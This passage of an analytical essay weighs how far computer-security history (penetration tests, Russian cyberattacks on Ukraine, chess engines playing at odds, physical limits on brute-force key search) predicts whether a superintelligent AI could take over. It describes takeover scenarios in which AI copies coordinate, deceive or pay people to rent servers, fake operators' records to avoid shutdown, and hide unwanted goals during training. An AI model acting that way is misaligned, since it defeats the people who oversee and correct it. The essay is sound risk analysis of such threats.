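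The low cost of the attacks on Zero Energy supports part of this argument. At $168 a run, a company with access to a model without the usual safeguards could attack its own network every week for less than $9,000 a year. A criminal with the same access could attack that network just as cheaply, so the result depends on who gets the best models first and how fast defenders can make repairs.

At present defenders usually have a head start. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it also launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who thought Anthropic was exaggerating, partly because GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of security tests. That result is a good argument against treating Mythos Preview as unique, but it also makes the head start look shorter, because a second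 company had a comparable model. The best models also have a limited lead over those that anyone can download and run without supervision. AISI found in 2025 that this lead was 6 to 10 months, and its later measurements showed narrower gaps. It warned that these measurements do not show how soon downloadable models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

Repairs are a bigger problem. Haigh advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, and to disconnect old systems they cannot repair or monitor. He admitted that none of this advice was new. Many organisations have ignored it for years, so attackers with AI could succeed using familiar weaknesses.

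The record of exploited vulnerabilities does not yet clearly favour either side. The share of listed vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed steady, so the average flaw has not become more dangerous. But the list has roughly doubled in a year, so attackers are exploiting about twice as many.

Schneier's forecast has the weakness that Herley identified, because "in the end" sets no date by which it could be proved wrong. A range like Zero Energy could test it more precisely. AISI could give defenders a week to find and repair flaws in one copy of the network with the help of GPT-6.2 Astra, leave an identical copy alone, and then have the same model attack both. If the repaired copy fell just as often as the other, that would be evidence against Schneier's view. The view would gain some support if the repaired copy held against that model and its successor.

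Cryptography may be the harder case for defenders, because replacing a weak algorithm everywhere protects only the messages sent afterward. An attacker may have been recording encrypted messages for years, and could still read them if the weaknesses announced in December make that possible.

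## Where the comparison with a superintelligent attacker holds and fails

People who correctly predicted that a system would be broken, without knowing how, relied on general facts about the attacker and the target. Somebody wanted to get in, could practise beforehand and try repeatedly, and needed to succeed only briefly. Some of these facts would also hold for a superintelligence trying to take over the world, but others might not.

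### Whether there is an attacker

A penetration test always has an attacker, because the owner hires one. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would want to attack anyone, and Quintin Pope, in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), argues that security is a poor guide to the answer. If a filter blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers study it, and soon it blocks almost none. Training an AI usually involves no such opponent, because the training procedure does not adapt to defeat techniques that worked before. Pope therefore thinks a technique that gave AIs good values 99% of the time would be very close to a full solution.

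Pope adds that machine learning tolerates changes that would ruin a security system. Swapping neighbouring layers of a model barely affects its performance, but swapping the steps of a cryptographic protocol usually produces nonsense or a security hole.

A commenter on Pope's post replied that the danger comes from what the training produces. An AI trained towards the wrong goal might think about how to defeat its developers, even though the training process does not, so developers need to look for flaws in a training goal before they use it. Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, but argued that a future adversary cannot sabotage today's training.

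The two agree that security thinking applies once an AI is hostile. They disagree about how often training would produce a hostile AI, and no record of broken ciphers or networks can settle that. An intermediate case is a model that picks up unwanted goals partway through training and behaves well to protect them. Its developers would face an adversary before training ended.

Whether a 99% success rate is close to a solution also depends on how many AIs people train. If developers use the technique on 100 separately trained AIs and the failures are independent, the chance that all 100 turn out well is 0.99^100, or about 37%. One failure might not matter if the other 99 AIs could contain it, but 99% would be far too low if a single hostile AI could win anyway.

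### How many tries the attacker gets

Most attackers on the internet can fail many times with few consequences. If each try has an independent 30% chance of success, an attacker with ten tries has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 30% for an attacker with one try.

An AI that people would shut down after a failed takeover seems closer to the single try. However, that assumes people would notice the failure. Suppose that each try succeeds with probability p, and that defenders notice each failed try with probability c and then stop the attacker for good, while an attacker whose failure goes unnoticed simply tries again. The chance that the attacker eventually succeeds is

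p ÷ (p + c(1 − p))

| Chance that defenders notice a failed try | Chance of eventual success, if each try has a 30% chance |
|---|---|
| 100% | 30% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 1% | 98% |

The testers of American weapon systems often went unnoticed, which suggests that the lower rows can be realistic for the early steps of an attack. Noticing an intruder may also not be enough to stop an attack. *The Subversive Trilemma* (Lennart Maschmeyer, 2021) examines Russian cyber operations against Ukraine, including one that cut off electricity in December 2015. All the affected power companies had discovered the intruders months earlier, but none acted.

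Defenders who do act have simple remedies. In a Lawfare article, Maschmeyer points out that the victim of a hidden operation can cancel the stolen passwords, fix the flaws and remove the hostile software. An open takeover attempt would be much harder to miss than a stolen password, so the 30% row fits the final step better than the early ones.

Yudkowsky is more concerned about how many tries the defenders get. His *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) compares humanity to France in 1940, which had spent a decade building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its borders, but had left a gap at the Ardennes forest. French generals expected a German army to need at least three days to get through the forest, and probably a week, which would give them time to bring up troops. The Germans came through too quickly for that, and France fell before it could use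 what it had learned.

A commenter on the essay observed that Germany also had only one try, and its plan worked. Each side in a war gets only one try and one side still wins, so the number of tries is little help in predicting the winner.

The attacker does have the advantage of choosing when to act. Joe Carlsmith, in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), warns that people may not know when AIs first become able to take over. He separates cases in which one AI could take over alone, several could do so by coordinating, or several could do so by seeking power separately, over a short or a long period. A single AI would probably get one serious try at a time of its choosing. Separate attempts over many years would give the AIs more tries, but also give people time to learn from each failure. Those tries would not be independent, because both the defences and the AIs would change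 between them.

### Practising on a copy

Software is unusually easy to practise attacking, because an attacker can test attacks repeatedly on a copy. Karger and Schell practised on a second Multics machine, and the program that beat KataGo trained against a fixed copy of it. Nobody can copy an army or a government to practise on in this way.

The Ukrainian operations show how attacks can fall short when attackers can rehearse only part of the job. By Maschmeyer's account, the hackers behind the 2015 blackout needed five months to reach the control systems and another fourteen to learn how to operate them. Workers restored power within six hours by switching to manual control. The hackers then spent another year preparing a more destructive attack on Kyiv, with software that could in theory have damaged the equipment. But they missed that the system reversed network addresses, so some of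 the commands their software sent made no sense, and power returned in an hour and a quarter.

A superintelligence would probably have caught the mistake about the addresses. It might find people's reactions harder to predict. An AI that talks to millions of people could practise persuading individuals, but it could not practise predicting how several governments would respond to the first sign of a takeover, because they have never had to respond to one.

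Yudkowsky makes a similar point about human engineers, using the example of Mars Observer, a probe NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel vapours leaked past a valve, built up during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA's engineers knew all the relevant physics and had experience of earlier probes, but they could not fully reproduce the journey on Earth. Yudkowsky concludes that people should not expect their first attempt at controlling a superintelligence to work.

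The argument also applies to the superintelligence's own plan. A takeover would be a first attempt at something nobody could fully test, and, unlike a space probe, it would face people trying to stop it. A superintelligence would be better than NASA at foreseeing problems, and it could choose a plan whose early steps would look innocent if they failed. The analogy doesn't show that these advantages would be enough for the takeover to succeed.

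### From a breach to lasting control

*What can we learn from insecure domains?*, a forum post, describes it as puzzling that people can still use large systems if attackers can break into most of them. People buy cryptocurrency although one mistaken click can lose all their money, and they type credit card numbers into badly maintained computers. The world has also lived with error-prone nuclear weapons for decades. The post suggests that a general law may let people work safely in dangerous surroundings.

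Commenters instead gave a separate explanation for each case. Careful owners keep their cryptocurrency offline, banks reverse fraudulent payments, and nuclear states watch each other. One commenter also questioned whether these systems were as safe as they looked, since fraudsters had stolen on the order of $100 billion in pandemic relief and the world had come close to nuclear war. These explanations are more convincing than a general law, but some of the safeguards they describe would not protect people from a superintelligence. A bank, for example, can reverse a payment only while it controls its own records. One commenter also pointed out that people can't reject a bullet the way a computer can reject a message.

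For ordinary computers, much of the explanation is economic. Herley (2016) points out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that a criminal's average gain per attack has to exceed the average cost, including failed attacks. Stealing a bank password is easier than keeping the money, because banks can cancel most transfers. The thief has to recruit people to pass the money on irreversibly, and each recruit is useful only once or twice. Herley cites a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 and apparently earned its operators only $2.7 million.

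Choosing victims is also expensive. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and a criminal needs one attack in 20 to pay off, the criminal must find signs that are about 500 times as common among good targets as among everyone else. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), an earlier paper that Herley co-wrote, gives the example of people who use their dog's name as a password. An attacker who learns one dog's name may get into a bank account, but learning a million of them costs more than the accounts are worth.

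These limits would protect people much less from an AI that wanted control instead of money. Herley concedes that the defender must block every attack when a target is infinitely valuable or attacks cost nothing. The target would be close to infinitely valuable to a superintelligence seeking to take over the world. The survival of online banking is therefore weak evidence that people would survive such an attacker.

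States make a better comparison, since they often attack for power. Maschmeyer examined five major Russian operations against Ukraine and found that most achieved little. In 2014 hackers disrupted the election commission's computers four days before a presidential vote, but the commission restored them from backups in time. A 2015 attack caused a blackout that affected 230,000 people, less than 1% of the population. The 2017 NotPetya attack measurably reduced Ukraine's national income, but it spread much further than Maschmeyer thinks the hackers intended. He argues that attackers who want more speed, damage or control usually have to give up some of the other two.

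Others dispute how general this is. Jason Healey (2022) objects that Maschmeyer's low estimate of cyber operations leaves out several important factors. An article in War on the Rocks, a magazine about military affairs, attributes the slowness of American operations to how the military organised them, not to the technology. An AI would not necessarily have the same organisational problems. But it would still have to stay hidden while it learned how each system worked, and that part of Maschmeyer's argument is the most likely to apply to an AI.

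The best argument that an AI could turn access into lasting control is Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes. The argument does not require superintelligence. Karnofsky estimates that the computing power used to train the first AI with human-level skills could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. That would be more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves. He then supposes that the copies coordinate against humans.

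The AIs would need a place where people could not switch them off. Karnofsky suggests that they could pay, deceive or threaten people into renting property and servers for them, or fake the records at the companies that run them so that the AIs appeared to be working normally. From such a base they could earn money, build weapons and wait. He compares them to rebels who avoid hopeless isolated attacks and wait until they can rise up together.

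Karnofsky's essay deals with what happens after a break-in, which penetration tests hardly cover because red teams stop once they have proved they got in. But he offers a plausible story and some arithmetic instead of a record of similar cases, and he calls the details speculative. Many real rebellions have failed because someone informed on the rebels or the rebels misjudged the moment. His story is more worrying if people have already given AIs control of factories and weapons, because the AIs would then need to seize much less.

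### A wider gap than any in the record

Nearly all the attackers and defenders in the security record were people. A superintelligence would exceed its opponents' abilities by more than any red team has. *The Problem*, which presents the case that AI is extremely dangerous, argues that human ability is not an upper limit and that AI with human-level generality would probably soon lead to far more capable AI.

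*What can we learn from insecure domains?* suggests that the least able people who use the internet successfully might have an IQ in the 80s, and the best malware writers one above 150. It then asks whether ordinary people would still cope if the malware writer had an IQ of 1,000. No IQ test could measure such a score, but the problem it illustrates is real, because nobody has data on a gap that large.

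Extending a trend does not solve this. Suppose three generations of AI break into 50, 75 and 90 of the same 100 networks. The odds of success triple each time, from 1 to 1 up to 9 to 1, and if that trend continued, the fifth generation would break into about 99. But the first three results would also be possible if five of the networks had no flaw that any attacker could use, in which case no generation could break into more than 95.

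A takeover forecast concerns a single target, so it matters which group that target belongs to. Human society looks much more like the 95 than the five, because it is enormous, nobody designed it as a whole, and most of its parts trust one another. A more intelligent attacker might also find routes that no defender had thought of as attacks, as the discoverers of Spectre did. Both points suggest that a wider gap in intelligence between attacker and defender would make some kind of breach more likely.

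A wider gap in ability would help less wherever the outcome depends on something other than finding flaws. One commenter suggested studying the extinction of the dodo instead of computer security, because there a large gap in ability was fatal even though people were not trying to wipe the birds out. But rats and other animals from the ships helped to finish off the dodo, and people, despite their greater intelligence, have never managed to get rid of rats in most of the places rats have reached, because rats hide well and breed quickly.

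### What material is worth against skill

Humans would start with nearly all the resources in a contest against a superintelligent attacker. That advantage looked reassuring in an experiment by the blogger titotal, where a casual player could usually beat Stockfish when it started without its queen, but newer results are less reassuring.

Leela Chess Zero is another free chess program, and volunteers have developed versions of it for games in which it starts with less material. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 slow games played in November 2025 in which Leela started without a rook. The human players' average rating was 2166, far above a casual player's. They had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played at the speed of a fast game. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5.

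Every human who won scored at least 97% on the website's accuracy measure, which compares a player's moves with Stockfish's. Some humans lost with scores above 90%. Even with an extra rook, the humans could make very few mistakes if they were to win.

Leela does even better in fast games. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, a post on the forum TalkChess, reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, lost to it 9.5 to 4.5 when it played without one of its rooks. He had expected the extra rook to make more difference. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a challenge in which the program started without its queen and its opponent without a knight. The grandmaster Jeffery Xiong eventually won the prize, 20 to 14, but several other grandmasters failed.

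| What Leela gives up | Speed of the game | Human with roughly even chances |
|---|---|---|
| A knight | Slow | Strong grandmaster, rated about 2600 |
| A rook | Slow | International master, rated about 2400 |
| Its queen | Fast | Close to an international master |
| Its queen, in return for a knight | Fast | Better than an ordinary grandmaster |

Part of the difference from titotal's result comes from training. Stockfish chooses moves as if its opponent will find the best reply, which is a bad way to recover from a lost position. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that when a program starts with less material, keeping up the tension matters much more than playing the best moves, and the program may even have to sacrifice more pawns. Playing from behind is a separate skill that a program can learn. A superintelligence would know that it was starting with few resources and could prepare for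 that.

Extra time helps the weaker player almost as much as extra material. An international master has about even chances against Leela Chess Zero when the engine starts without a rook in a slow game, or without its queen in a fast one. By Leela's evaluation, a rook is worth about four pawns at the start of the game and a queen about eight, so the extra time is worth roughly four pawns to the human. Defenders could benefit in the same way from anything that forces a conflict to move at human speed, such as controls that people must operate by hand.

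But a chess program that starts without a rook cannot bring one in from outside the game, whereas an AI could earn money, steal computing power or recruit allies. Carlsmith recommends keeping the rest of the world strong enough that no single AI could win alone. He warns, however, that people might need other powerful AIs to hold the first one back, and that the AIs could then win if they all cooperated against humans.

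### Limits that intelligence cannot remove

Some defences hold whatever the attacker's ability, such as a properly used one-time pad or, within its stated distance, a certified image classifier.

Physics also limits an attacker who tries every key. An ordinary computer at room temperature must use at least 3 × 10^−21 joules to erase one bit of information. Erasing just one bit for each possible 256-bit key would take about 2^256 times as much, or 3 × 10^56 joules. The Sun will give off about 10^44 joules in its lifetime, so the search would need the lifetime output of more than a trillion suns. A quantum computer would need far fewer steps, roughly 2^128, but that is still far too many for any machine people know how to build.

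However, a limit of this kind only rules out searching for the key, and a clever attacker would not do that. It might instead find a shortcut in the mathematics, as people did with RSA-129, or persuade somebody to hand over the key.

Physical limits on the attacker may be more useful. An AI needs electricity, chips and machines that run in known places, and building a factory would take it longer than planning one. People could cut it off from these resources until it had its own supply.

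Some events are also very hard to predict no matter how well one reasons. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about twenty days. This would hurt a long plan that depended on exact predictions, but it would matter less to an AI that adjusted its plan as events unfolded.

### The steps to a takeover

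Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), breaks the danger into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones have happened. He calls his numbers subjective and unstable, but the breakdown shows where the security record is relevant.

| Step by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Does the security record help? |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AIs that plan and act with advanced skills | 65% | No |
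| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | No |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | Hardly |
| Some of the unsafe AIs seek power in very damaging ways | 65% | Hardly |
| This grows until humans permanently lose control | 40% | Partly |
| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% | No |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that do not fit the steps, and he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) similarly separates the claims that AIs will have the wrong goals and seek power from the claim that they will succeed. The security precedent is almost entirely about whether they will succeed.

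Even there it covers only part of the way. One can divide the fifth step into four smaller ones, each again assuming that the earlier ones have happened:

1. The AI gets into the computers it needs. The record is informative here, at least for large, ordinary systems.
2. People fail to find and stop it in time. Penetration tests provide some evidence, but few of them involve defenders who know that they are under attack and are free to respond.
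3. It gains enough control over energy, weapons and institutions to overpower people. The closest evidence is a small number of attacks by states, most of which achieved little.
4. It keeps that control for good. The record contains nothing comparable.

If each of these has an 80% chance, the chance of all four is 41%, close to Carlsmith's figure for the whole step, and the total risk is 5.3%. If a reader then becomes certain of the first because of the security record, the total rises to 6.6%. Raising one probability from q to 1 multiplies the total by 1/q, so even a reader who had put the first at 50% would only double the estimate.

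The increase could be even smaller, because an AI might not need to break in. If companies and governments had already given it access to the systems it needed, the first step would be nearly certain regardless of the security record.

The third step can change the total much more. If a reader accepts that the AI would get in but lowers its chance of turning access into enough power from 80% to 10%, the total is 0.8%.
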